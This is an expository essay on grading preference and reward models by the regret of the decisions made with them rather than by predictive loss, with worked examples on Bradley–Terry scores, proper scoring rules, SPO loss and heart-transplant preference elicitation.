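# Judging preference models by the regret of the decisions made with them

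## How two preference models with equal predictive loss can differ in regret

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options a person or a group of people prefers. It usually gives each option a numerical score and predicts that people will tend to choose the option with the higher score. Economists, health researchers, marketers and transport planners have long fitted such models to people's choices. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) collects newer uses that come closer to having the model make the decision, including who should receive a donated kidney, how to divide food among food banks, and how a large language model should respond to a prompt. Developers of language models call their preference models reward models. They use them to score an AI system's outputs, then use the scores to train the system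 or to select among its outputs.

In all of these cases, a person or a program acts on the model's predictions. We can therefore grade the model by how often it predicts people's choices correctly, or by how much people lose when decisions follow its predictions. Two models that do equally well on the first measure can differ by a factor of several hundred on the second.

### From comparisons to scores

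Preference models are usually trained on pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and says which they prefer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) represents each answer as the two options plus a pair of numbers: (1, 0) if the person prefers option A, (0, 1) if they prefer option B, and (0.5, 0.5) if they have no preference. Many studies don't allow the third answer.

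The standard way to turn a pile of such answers into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If option A has score a and option B has score b, the predicted probability that someone picks A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If a commuter scores the train at 2.2 and the bus at 0, the formula gives a probability of 0.90 that they choose the train. With equal scores, the probability is 0.50. In practice, the analyst starts from the recorded answers and finds the scores that make them most probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the canonical reward model this way.

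Adding 100 to both of the commuter's scores doesn't change the model's predictions, because the formula uses only the gap between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. The gap reflects how consistently people pick the train over the bus, which can differ from how much they care about the choice. A commuter might take the train nine days in ten while hardly minding the bus, so it helps to have a separate term, true utility, for the often unobserved value that an option has for the people whose preferences the model predicts.

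### Scoring the predictions

A predictive loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the recorded preferences. The three common losses each average a penalty over the test cases.

The error rate is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the option that the person rejected:

error rate = wrong predictions / all predictions.

Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so a model that gets 99 of 100 comparisons right has an accuracy of 0.99 and an error rate of 0.01. Measuring accuracy also requires a convention for equal scores. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), which measures how well reward models generalise by their accuracy on unseen comparisons, counts a tie as half right.

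Log loss also takes the model's confidence into account. If p is the probability that the model gave to the option the person actually chose, then

log loss = average of −ln p.

Suppose the model assigns the train a probability of 0.9. The penalty is 0.105 if the commuter takes the train and 2.303 if the commuter takes the bus, to which the model assigned 0.1. A model that always assigns each option 0.5 scores 0.693. Minimising log loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the answers, which is how analysts fit the Bradley–Terry model.

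The Brier score uses a square where log loss uses a logarithm:

Brier score = average of (1 − p)².

The commuter's train day now costs the model 0.01 and the bus day 0.81.

Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability. If the commuter takes the train 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 gets an average Brier score of 0.21, and an overconfident forecast of 0.9 gets 0.25. Rewarding honest probabilities accounts for much of the appeal of these losses, but neither formula includes a term for what the commuter gains by catching the train.

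### From a prediction to a decision

To get from a prediction to an action one needs a decision rule. The simplest is "take the option with the highest predicted score". Regret is then the true utility of the best available option minus the true utility of the option that the rule selected:

regret = u(best option) − u(selected option).

If the train is worth 7 to the commuter and the bus 5, the regret is 2 when the rule selects the bus and zero when it selects the train, however badly the model misjudged the probabilities. The difference of 2 is the stake of the choice. For any choice between two options, regret equals the stake if the rule selects the worse option and zero if it selects the better one. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) prove in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* that their SPO loss, the regret of a decision optimised on predicted costs, reduces to the ordinary error rate in a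 two-class problem where all stakes are equal.

Despite its name, the "regret preference model" of Knox and colleagues is a hypothesis about how people form preferences, not a way of grading a model by its consequences. Under this hypothesis, people favour the stretch of behaviour that departs least from the best available decisions.

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, give a small example of two predictions with equal squared error but different regret. Someone can take one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. One model predicts 1.5 and 3, and another predicts 2.5 and 2. Each is off by 1 on a single item, so their squared errors are equal. The first model still ranks the better item higher and has no regret, but the second reverses the order and has a regret of 0.5. Even a prediction of 0.5 and 3, with four times the squared error, has no regret,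 because it only exaggerates the true difference between the items.

The same is true of yes-or-no decisions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, study a program that predicts the probability that a robot's push will cause an accident and allows the push only if that probability is at or below a threshold. In the simplest version, the loss from going ahead is the true accident probability, and the loss from holding back is fixed at the threshold. The regret of a wrong decision is therefore the distance between the true probability and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.20, if the true risk is 0.60 and the program predicts 0.95, the error is 0.35, but the robot correctly holds back and the regret is zero. If the true risk is 0.05 and the program predicts 0.25, the error is only 0.20,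 but the robot wrongly holds back and the regret is 0.15. Shi and colleagues conclude that average probability error does not determine regret.

In both cases, errors differ in their effect on regret because only some of them cross a boundary. Two models with equal predictive loss can also differ in regret when all their errors cross the boundary and are the same size. The difference then depends only on which choices each model gets wrong.

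### A thousand choices

Suppose a program makes 1,000 choices for people, each between two options. In 990 of them, such as which of two sandwiches to order, the stake is 1. In the other ten, such as which of two operations to have, the stake is 500. These ten are the high-stakes cases, meaning choices whose stake is far above the average. Assume that the recorded preferences are correct, so people lose the stake whenever a model disagrees with the record.

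Three candidate models, R, H and M, each give a probability of 0.9 to the option they rank higher in every one of the thousand choices. Model R ranks the options wrongly in ten routine choices. Model H ranks them wrongly only in the ten high-stakes choices. Model M ranks them correctly in all ten high-stakes choices but wrongly in 100 routine ones.

R and H both have a log loss of 0.99 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 2.303 = 0.127 and a Brier score of 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.018. For M, the weights are 0.90 and 0.10, which gives a log loss of 0.325 and a Brier score of 0.090. Each model's regret is the total regret from its mistakes divided by 1,000. R makes ten mistakes at 1 each, which gives 0.01. H makes ten at 500 each, which gives 5, and M makes 100 at 1 each, which gives 0.1.

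| | Model R | Model H | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong picks | 10 routine | 10 high-stakes | 100 routine |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Log loss | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.325 |
| Brier score | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.090 |
| Utility lost in total | 10 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Mean regret | 0.01 | 5 | 0.1 |

R and H tie on every predictive measure in the table, but decisions that follow H lead to 500 times as much regret. The two models would also tie on any other loss that averages a penalty over the cases, if the penalty depends only on the probability and the recorded answer, because both models give the recorded answer a probability of 0.9 in 990 cases and 0.1 in ten.

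Better calibration wouldn't help either. R and H are both underconfident, since they assign a probability of 0.9 to the option they favor and are right 99% of the time. M also assigns 0.9 but is right 90% of the time, so it is the only one of the three with good overall calibration. Raising all of R's and H's probabilities to 0.99 would lower the log loss of both to 0.056 but leave their regrets unchanged, because the decision rule depends only on which option ranks first. Checking calibration separately on the high-stakes cases would reveal the problem with H, but only if one already knew which cases those were.

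Predictive loss can also favor the model with the higher regret, which is a more serious problem than a tie that a finer measurement might resolve. Model M makes ten times as many mistakes as H and has more than twice the log loss, so anyone choosing by predictive loss would keep H. But decisions made with M have a fiftieth of the regret of those made with H. Even a model that got every routine choice wrong and the ten high-stakes ones right would have a mean regret of 0.99, about a fifth of H's, with an accuracy of 1%.

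The Bradley–Terry formula ties the score gap between two options to how consistently people choose between them. People choose inconsistently for reasons, such as haste or an unfamiliar question, that may have little to do with how much the answer matters, so a probability of 0.9 can be reasonable even at a stake of 500. If score gaps were utility gaps, that stake would push the probability to practically 1. The example holds every probability at 0.9 so that the models have equal predictive loss and differ only in where they make mistakes.

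### The missing term

The gap has an exact expression. Write s for the stake of a choice and e for the model's error on it, which is 1 if the model ranks the two options wrongly and 0 otherwise. The regret of the choice is s × e. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

mean regret = error rate × mean stake + covariance of stake and error.

This rearranged definition of covariance is useful because it separates the error rate, which an accuracy test can measure, from the covariance, which it can't. The mean stake depends only on the choices, so it is the same for every model. The covariance is positive when a model's mistakes fall on choices that matter more than average and negative when they fall on choices that matter less, and predictive loss carries no information about it.

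In the example, the mean stake is (990 × 1 + 10 × 500) / 1,000 = 5.99. For both R and H, the error rate times the mean stake is 0.01 × 5.99, or about 0.06, which is the expected regret from ten mistakes scattered at random. The covariance is −0.05 for R, which lowers its regret to 0.01, and +4.94 for H, which raises its regret to 5. Nearly all of H's regret therefore comes from the covariance, which the predictive scores leave out.

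The two covariances differ greatly in size because regret can't fall below zero. With ten mistakes, a fortunate placement can save at most the initial 0.06, while an unfortunate one can add more than eighty times that. When a few choices carry most of the value, the placement of errors can therefore raise regret far more than it can lower it. Even a model that is wrong on only one high-stakes choice and right on the remaining 999 has a mean regret of 0.5, five times that of M.

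People who evaluate classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) have long known a version of this. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) treats the error rate as a special case of expected cost, a measure that gives each type of mistake, such as a missed illness or a false alarm, a weight the evaluator sets in advance. This improves on the error rate when one type of mistake is reliably worse than another, but it would not separate R from H, whose mistakes may well be of the same type. Separating them requires weights that vary from case to case, as in *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015), which calls for a measure based on the actual cost of each example.

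Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, write a classifier's total cost as the number of mistakes of each type times their average cost, plus the sum of the differences between each actual mistake's cost and that average. This form closely parallels the identity. To see how often the second sum matters, they used churn prediction, where a company tries to predict which customers will leave and the cost of missing one depends on what that customer pays. They ranked many sets of predictions by true cost and by a weighted accuracy that uses only average costs, then compared the rankings. The rankings agreed strongly for ordinary customer data and for credit scoring. The agreement broke down when they added a few very large customers, roughly when 2% of customers or fewer brought in 60% of the revenue or more. Average costs still did well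 when the very large customers brought in 40% of the revenue or less, or made up at least 5% of customers.

Those thresholds are a useful first guide to when to worry, and the thousand choices above fall well within the worrying range, with 1% of the cases holding 83% of the total stake. But the thresholds may be too reassuring. Lombardo and colleagues generated their predictions by assigning labels to customers at random, so errors did not tend to fall on the valuable customers. A real model might make more errors on high-stakes choices, because these are often rare and unusual, and so hard to learn from data. Ordinary training does little to correct for this. In the example, the ten choices between operations supply only 1% of the terms in the log loss. If errors cluster on high-stakes choices, average costs could mislead even when the stakes are much less concentrated than the simulation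 suggests.

A related case with real models comes from robotics. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested AI models that watch a recording of a robot at work and rate, from 1 to 5, how far it got with its task. When they reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, many models changed their rating of the same recording from failure to success or the reverse. They also tried best-of-N selection, which keeps whichever of N candidates the model scores highest. Among models with similar average prediction error, those with more contradictory ratings selected worse recordings and had higher regret. This isn't a direct instance of R and H, because the cause is instability under rewording rather than stakes, but here too models with similar average error differed in regret.

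Regret is still hard to measure. If 100 of the thousand choices are drawn at random as a test set, about one time in three the set will contain no high-stakes cases, and H will have perfect accuracy and zero regret on it. Estimating regret requires knowing the stakes and having enough of the rare cases, and often an evaluator will have neither. The two-factor identity also holds only for choices between two options. With more options, the loss depends on which wrong option the rule selects.

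Mean regret is also an average, so it can obscure large losses on individual choices. Flanigan and Si simulated people who choose among five candidates for a scarce good, such as a kidney, by weighing five features, and who must answer every comparison even when they feel torn. A Bradley–Terry learner inferred the weights from their answers. When torn people favoured the candidate who most resembled themselves, the learned rule lost on average only 2.6% of the utility typically at stake in a choice, but on the single worst choice it lost 39% of the largest amount that any choice could put at stake. The corresponding figures were 0.5% and 21% when torn people flipped a coin, and 1.1% and 17% when they relied on their most important feature. Coin-flipping therefore led to lower mean regret than relying on one feature, but higher worst-case regret.

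### Four views

How to grade a preference model is therefore a matter of dispute, and the answers come down to four views.

- **Predictive accuracy**: grade the model by how well it predicts recorded preferences and leave the stakes to whoever uses the predictions, which ties R with H and puts M last.
- **Decision regret**: grade it by the true utility that people lose on average when decisions follow it, which puts R ahead of M and M far ahead of H.
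- **Worst-case regret**: grade it by the largest loss it could lead to, over the choices it may face or over all the utilities that the evidence leaves open, so that R and M tie at a loss of 1 and H stands at 500.
- **Stake-weighted prediction**: keep a predictive loss but let each case count in proportion to its stake, under which H's ten mistakes make up 83% of the total weight and M's hundred less than 2%.

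## The case for judging by predictive accuracy

It can still make sense to grade preference models by their predictions, even though decisions that follow model H lose 500 times as much utility as decisions that follow model R and no ordinary predictive loss separates the two. The developer of a model often doesn't know which decisions it will be used for, and a proper scoring rule averages regret over a wide range of them. People may also reuse the model later, when the available options have changed. Even when only one kind of decision matters, fitting a model to predict well can lead to better decisions than fitting it to decide well.

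### A proper score as an average of regrets

Suppose an online grocer has run out of a customer's usual coffee. It can send another brand or refund the money, and a preference model gives a probability x that the customer would rather have the other brand. The grocer sends the substitute if x is above a threshold θ and refunds the money otherwise.

The right threshold depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let an unwanted substitute cost θ and an unnecessary refund cost 1 − θ. If the true probability that the customer wants the substitute is p, sending it has an expected cost of θ(1 − p) and refunding has an expected cost of (1 − θ)p. Sending is cheaper exactly when p is greater than θ. A grocer who loses four times as much on an unwanted substitute as on an unnecessary refund should use a threshold of 0.8, and one whose costs are reversed should use 0.2.

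Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call the resulting penalty an elementary score. They double the costs for convenience. Leaving aside exact ties between x and θ, the score is

S_θ = 2θ if x > θ and the customer did not want the substitute,

S_θ = 2(1 − θ) if x < θ and the customer did want it,

S_θ = 0 otherwise.

At θ = 1/2 both mistakes have a penalty of 1, so the average elementary score is the error rate. Accuracy therefore measures how useful a model is to people for whom the two mistakes are equally bad.

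To cover people with other thresholds, one can add up the elementary scores over all values of θ, with a weight function h(θ) that sets how much each threshold counts:

score = ∫ S_θ h(θ) dθ, for θ from 0 to 1.

The statistician Mark Schervish studied this representation in 1989. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule has this form for some choice of weights h. All the weight can also be on a single threshold, as it is for the error rate.

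Weighting all thresholds equally, h(θ) = 1, gives the Brier score. Suppose the model gives x = 0.9 and the customer did want the substitute. Only grocers with thresholds above 0.9 made a mistake, and each loses 2(1 − θ). Adding up these losses from 0.9 to 1 gives the Brier penalty, (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If the customer did not want the substitute, every grocer with a threshold below 0.9 made a mistake and loses 2θ. Adding up these losses from 0 to 0.9 again gives the Brier penalty, which is now 0.9² = 0.81.

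Weighting thresholds in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) gives log loss. When the customer wants the substitute, the factor 1 − θ in the penalty cancels the one in the weight, leaving 1/θ, and integrating that from x to 1 gives −ln x. The weight at a threshold of 0.01 or 0.99 is about 25 times the weight at 0.5, so log loss mostly reflects the interests of people who act on a very small chance or only when they are nearly certain.

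The elementary score also includes unavoidable losses, since even a grocer who knows p will sometimes guess wrong. Once we subtract these, a grocer with threshold θ has an expected regret of 2|θ − p| if θ lies between the forecast x and the truth p, and no regret otherwise. Averaged over users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this regret is (x − p)², which is the amount by which the model's expected Brier score exceeds the best attainable one.

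For the robot studied by Shi and colleagues, a predicted accident risk of 0.95 did no harm because the true risk of 0.60 was also above the threshold of 0.20. But the same prediction would mislead anyone whose threshold lay between 0.60 and 0.95, so a developer who doesn't know the users' thresholds has good reason to count it as an error.

A Murphy curve shows the average elementary score at each threshold separately. Its height at 1/2 is the error rate, and the area under it is the mean Brier score. If one model's curve lies below another's at every threshold, that model has the lower average score under every proper scoring rule, and users do better with it whatever their threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew these curves for several agencies' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. They found that the curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration lay below the Korean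 Space Weather Agency's at every threshold, so users had no reason to prefer the Korean forecasts, whatever their threshold.

When two models' curves cross, no ranking of the models holds for every user. The Korean forecasts had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But their log loss was infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin, because at least once they gave zero probability to something that then happened. The error rates were nearly equal, at 0.273 and 0.275. Someone choosing between the two would have to compare the curves at their own threshold. Two models can even have the same Brier score and still differ greatly in how useful they are to a given user, since curves of different shapes can have equal areas under them.

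The choice between Brier score and log loss is therefore a judgement about decisions. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, rejected log loss because he found its implied judgement about small probabilities unacceptable. Forecasters can also choose their weights deliberately. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) recommends picking a scoring rule that gives suitable weight to the thresholds on which people act, such as the 60% chance of a thunderstorm above which a hypothetical city cancels its fireworks.

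I think this is a strong argument for using proper scoring rules instead of the simple error rate. It is a weaker argument against regret, because the weights are assigned to thresholds, not to stakes.

The threshold θ fixes the ratio between the losses from the two mistakes but not their size. The two losses add up to 2 for every θ, whether the decision is about coffee or surgery.

If each case has its own stake, the mean loss at θ also depends on the covariance between stake and elementary score. The Murphy curve omits this covariance, as the error rate did. If x is the probability that the person prefers the option the model ranks higher, models R and H have the same Murphy curve, so no choice of weights h can distinguish them. Schervish's representation therefore supports predictive accuracy where stakes are similar, or at least unrelated to the model's errors. That may be true of a grocer's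 substitutions, but it is a risky assumption for a model that also handles choices between operations.

### Reusing a model for new decisions

A model's regret depends on the options available as well as on the model. Suppose a transplant network scores policies from 0 to 1 on survival and fairness, and its members' true weights on the two are 0.8 and 0.2. This year it can adopt a policy that scores (0.9, 0.8) or one that scores (0.5, 0.4). Since the first policy scores higher on both, even a model with the weights reversed selects it and has no regret.

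Next year the options are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9), with true utilities of 0.76 and 0.42. The model with reversed weights scores them at 0.34 and 0.78, so it selects the wrong policy, with a regret of 0.34. A model with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would have selected the right policy in both years.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that a bound on regret for one set of feasible policies does not generally carry over to another set, whereas a close estimate of the weights does. This matters for real transplant policy because donor supply, the patient population and clinical practice all change. If the estimated and true weights, each scaled to length 1, are within a distance ε, then the estimated utility of any outcome vector of length 1 is within ε of its true utility.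 Choosing the outcome with the highest estimated utility then leads to regret of at most 2ε, whichever of these outcomes are available.

They asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems instead of comparing individual patients. Each result had six components:

- life years gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among patients still waiting
- the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year
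- the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance that hearts travel

Participants saw two hypothetical results side by side and picked one or answered "too close to call". The results didn't have to be achievable by any current policy.

The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six components. If someone prefers result A to result B, the program discards every set of weights that would score B higher. It then asks about two new results that score equally under a central point among the remaining weights, so either answer removes a good part of them. After at most 30 such questions, it switches to a second procedure, which starts from a fine grid of candidate weights. The person's answers rank a small random sample of candidates, the program removes every candidate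 this ranking rules out, and the process repeats. If the answers contain no errors, the final weights are within ε of the true ones.

With ε at 0.05, the 26 people who finished needed about 40 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Each then answered ten random comparisons as a test. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" responses. Many of the wrong predictions were on close calls, since agreement rose to 91.2% when Zilberstein and colleagues forgave disagreements where the predicted utilities differed by no more than 0.1. They also gave language models the participants' earlier answers and written explanations. For the 13 participants who had written explanations, the best language model predicted 79.2% of the test answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum.

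On average, participants put a weight of 0.37 on life years gained, 0.28 on survival while waiting and only 0.04 on distance. Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy on data from January to March 2019 to maximise utility under these average weights, and simulated the rest of the year. The policy achieved 95% of the utility that an allocator with perfect foresight could have reached, compared with 66% for the current US rules.

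The 95% figure is good evidence that the optimiser works but little evidence that the weights are right, because the comparison uses those same elicited weights to define utility. A simple policy that always gives the heart to the patient with the most predicted life years to gain reached 92%. That policy ignores five of the six goals, to which participants gave nearly two thirds of the weight. So on this set of policies, one can be badly wrong about what people value and lose very little utility, which is the concern behind the reuse argument. The study doesn't test reuse directly, though, since it optimises for a single simulated setting.

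The guarantee on the weights also depends on error-free answers. In simulations with random errors in utility of up to 0.1 in the answers, the distance between fitted and true weights rose well above the target of 0.05 but stayed under 0.35. Real people make errors too, and their values may not fit a weighted sum.

A model can also predict choices accurately without estimating the weights closely. In the two-year example, the model with reversed weights predicts this year's choice correctly, so its accuracy is perfect even though its weights are badly wrong. Accuracy on a narrow set of comparisons therefore carries over to new options no better than regret does. A wide variety of comparisons helps, which is why Zilberstein and colleagues used hypothetical results.

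Regret measured over a wide enough set of options gives the same protection. Zilberstein and colleagues show that if every outcome of length 1 is available, the largest possible regret equals half the squared distance between the chosen weights and the furthest weights still consistent with the answers. Reducing that regret to ε²/2 therefore means estimating the weights to within ε. The reuse argument applies only when regret is measured on today's options alone, and even then it does not matter to someone who expects those options to stay fixed.

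### When the model class contains the truth

Training the model on regret seems natural if the decision is known and the options won't change. Whether this works better depends on the model class, which is the family of formulas that training chooses from. A class is well specified if it contains a formula that describes how the data arise, and misspecified otherwise.

Estimate-then-optimise fits the model to predict, usually by least squares or maximum likelihood, and then chooses the best option according to the fitted model. Integrated training instead selects the model in the class whose decisions would have had the lowest regret on past data. Training on the SPO loss is one example.

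*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares the two in a simple problem. A program is given a number x between −1 and 1 and must choose z = −1 or z = 1. The cost is z times a noisy quantity whose average is x, so the right choice is −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative. The program must learn the cut-off between the two choices, which is actually 0. If it learns θ instead, its mean regret is θ²/2.

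Least squares estimates the cut-off from the average gap between x and the recorded quantity, so every past record improves the estimate. With n records and noise of variance σ², the mean regret is σ²/(2n). Integrated training compares cut-offs only through the decisions they would have produced. Two cut-offs between the same neighbouring values of x would have produced identical decisions, so integrated training has no basis for choosing between them. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 records, regret fell roughly as 1/n under estimate-then-optimise and as n^(−2/3) under integrated training. Cutting regret to a tenth therefore takes about 10 times as much data under estimate-then-optimise and about 32 times as much under integrated training.

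The general result depends on how often the best option only narrowly beats the next best. Let the probability that the gap is positive but smaller than δ shrink in proportion to δ^α, so that a larger α means fewer near-ties. Apart from logarithmic factors, Hu and colleagues prove that regret falls at least as fast as

n^(−(1 + α)/2) for estimate-then-optimise,

n^(−(1 + α)/(2 + α)) for integrated training.

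At α = 0 both rates are n^(−1/2), and at α = 1 they match the simulation. The proof requires costs that are linear in the decision, a well-specified class of limited complexity, and a single best option in almost every case.

It also requires that a model's squared error at almost every input be at most some constant κ times its average squared error. This condition matters for high-stakes cases. If the class includes models whose errors all fall on 1% of inputs, κ must be at least 100. At α = 1, the bound on regret grows with the square of κ. The faster rate still holds eventually, but it may take a great deal of data before it gives any useful assurance about the people in that 1%.

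Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, extend the comparison to nonlinear costs, such as those of a shop that orders stock before knowing demand. Regret falls as 1/n under both estimate-then-optimise and integrated training, so they compare the whole distribution of regret across possible datasets. With a well-specified class and enough data, estimate-then-optimise is no more likely than integrated training to exceed any given level of regret. This result is stronger than a lower mean, but it concerns the risk of drawing an unlucky dataset, not the risk of large losses on individual choices.

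Near the optimum, regret is approximately a quadratic function of the errors in the model's parameters. Maximum likelihood estimates those parameters as precisely as a large sample allows, so it also keeps regret low. This result holds only when expected costs are smooth and there is a unique best solution.

When the model class is misspecified, the order reverses and integrated training does better. As the data grows, maximum likelihood converges to the model in the class that predicts best, while integrated training converges to the one whose decisions have the lowest regret. These can be different models, in which case more data won't bring the regret of maximum likelihood down to that of integrated training.

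This can happen with the thousand choices. Suppose people always prefer the cheaper of two sandwiches and the more expensive of two operations, but the model class allows only one probability of preferring the cheaper option, which applies to both kinds of choice. Maximum likelihood sets it at 0.99, so the resulting decisions, like those of model H, are right about every sandwich and wrong about every operation, and lose 5,000. Integrated training would pick a probability below one half, which gets every operation right and every sandwich wrong, and lose 990. If the class allows a separate probability for operations, maximum likelihood gets both kinds of choice right and loses nothing.

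Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated finding the cheapest route across a five-by-five grid with uncertain travel costs. Their integrated method used SPO+, a more tractable stand-in for the SPO loss. Estimate-then-optimise did better when the model had the correct form. SPO+ did better when both methods had to use a linear model that was too simple, though its regret could still be high. With a flexible model that could approximate the true costs without matching them exactly, estimate-then-optimise again had lower regret, nearly as low as with the correct form.

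Developers who can use a flexible model are therefore often better off fitting it for prediction, even when the model is judged by regret. They may also have no alternative, because integrated training needs records of what each option cost, and a pairwise comparison records only which option the person preferred. But a flexible model can still have too little data. In the thousand choices, a model that treats operations separately has only ten records about them to learn from, and real answers about operations would be far less consistent than the ones assumed here.

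## The case for judging by the regret of decisions

People use preference models to make choices. When a commuter lets an app choose between the train and the bus, the accuracy of the app's forecast matters to the commuter only if it affects that choice. On this view, a score should measure what the commuter loses from a wrong choice.

The main statement of this view comes from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics used to plan routes, inventory and schedules. Elmachtoub and Grigas consider a program that must predict quantities it can't yet observe, such as travel times, and then chooses the decision that would be best if those predictions were correct.

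### The SPO loss

Let c be the list of true costs, ĉ the list of predicted costs, and w a decision, written as a list of how much of each item to use. The true cost of the decision is then c·w. Write w(ĉ) for the decision that is cheapest under the predictions, and z(c) for the lowest true cost that any permitted decision could have achieved. The SPO loss is

SPO loss = c·w(ĉ) − z(c).

Suppose two roads really take 30 and 40 minutes, and the program predicts 55 and 50. The driver takes the second road, and the loss is 10 minutes. If the program had predicted 5 and 90, its total error would have been larger, but the driver would have taken the first road and the loss would have been zero. For a preference model, the quantity to minimize is an option's true utility with the sign reversed, and the SPO loss is then the same as regret.

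The definition needs a rule for ties. If a model predicts a cost of zero for every road, all roads tie for cheapest, and w(ĉ) could be any of them. An evaluator who settled ties in the model's favour would credit it with whichever road turned out best, so this empty prediction would get a perfect score on every journey. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore assume that the driver takes the worst of the tied roads:

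SPO loss = max c·w − z(c), over all w that tie for cheapest under ĉ.

This rule can penalise an honest prediction. Suppose road 1 is equally likely to be 10 minutes faster or slower than road 2. A model that predicts equal times has a loss of 10 every day, because the rule breaks ties by choosing the worse road. A model that arbitrarily predicts that road 1 is faster has a loss of 10 on half the days, or 5 on average. A proper scoring rule would not reward such a guess. The problem rarely matters in practice, since exact ties between predictions are rare.

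Rescaling the predictions doesn't change the SPO loss. If the program multiplies all its predicted times by ten, it still predicts that the same road is fastest. Log loss does change, because multiplying the commuter's Bradley–Terry scores by ten turns a probability of 0.90 into near certainty. A low SPO loss is therefore not evidence that a model predicts the size of a preference correctly.

The formula also shows why the error rate is a special case of the SPO loss. Let the decision w be a number between −1/2 and 1/2, and let the true cost c be either +1 or −1. If the model predicts a positive cost, the decision with the lowest predicted cost is −1/2. When c is +1, the cost of that decision is −1/2, the lowest possible, so the loss is zero. When c is −1, the cost is 1/2 although −1/2 was available, so the loss is 1. Every mistake has a loss of 1, so the average loss is the error rate. If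 c is instead +s or −s, every mistake has a loss of s. This is the product of stake and error that produces the gap between models R and H. Grading a model by its error rate therefore means grading it by regret on the assumption that all stakes are equal.

### Two roads

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the difference with a driver who must choose between two roads after seeing a number x between 0 and 2. Each road's cost is a curved function of x, but they fit a straight line to each road's costs in 20 past records. The predicted best road changes where the two lines cross.

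The least-squares lines run close to the data, but they cross far from the point where the best road changes. For every x between that point and the crossing, the driver takes the wrong road. The lines that minimise the SPO loss fit the data poorly, yet they lead to the right road in all 20 records. Many other pairs of lines would do equally well, provided they cross between 0.8 and 0.9.

A version with simple numbers shows how this happens. Let x measure traffic, spread evenly between 0 and 2. Road 1 always has a travel time of 1 and road 2 has a travel time of x⁴, so road 2 is faster until x reaches 1. The least-squares line for road 2 is 6.4x − 3.2, which reaches 1 when x is only 0.66. Between 0.66 and 1, the driver takes road 1 although road 2 is faster. A cruder prediction, that road 2's travel time is x, has a mean squared error of 19.1, against 4.6 for the least-squares line, but it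 reaches 1 in the right place and so leads to no regret.

This happens because the least-squares line has to climb steeply to get close to road 2's cost in heavy traffic, which is 16 when x is 2. The driver doesn't need an accurate estimate there, because road 1 is obviously better. Accuracy matters near x = 1, where the two roads' costs are close and squared errors are small. A straight line can't be accurate everywhere, but a curve of the right shape would be, as in the well-specified case.

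### From SPO to SPO+

The SPO loss is easy to compute but hard to minimise. As the predictions change gradually, the loss stays flat until a different decision becomes the best one, and then it jumps. Most training methods adjust a model in small steps towards a lower loss, and a flat loss gives them no direction. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derive a substitute, the SPO+ loss, that is never lower than the SPO loss and has no flat steps or jumps.

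The derivation starts from an identity. All decisions that tie for cheapest under ĉ have the same predicted cost, z(ĉ). For any number α, one can therefore subtract αĉ·w and add αz(ĉ) without changing the loss:

SPO loss = max (c − αĉ)·w + αz(ĉ) − z(c), over all w that tie for cheapest under ĉ.

Three steps then lead to SPO+.

1. Take the maximum over all permitted decisions, not only the tied ones. A maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, so this gives an upper bound. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the bound is exact if one uses the best α for each record, and that larger values of α never make it worse.
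2. Fix α at 2 for every record. This loosens the bound, but a model can partly make up for a small α by predicting larger costs, since rescaling leaves its decisions unchanged.
3. Replace z(ĉ) with ĉ·w(c), the predicted cost of the decision that is truly best. This can't be lower than z(ĉ), which is the lowest predicted cost of any decision, and the two are close when the predictions are good.

The result is

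SPO+ loss = max (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w(c) − z(c), over all permitted w.

This loss is convex in the predictions, so training a linear model cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

For a choice between two options the formula becomes much simpler. Let s be the stake and g the predicted gap between the options, positive if the prediction favours the better one. Then

SPO+ loss = max(0, s − 2g).

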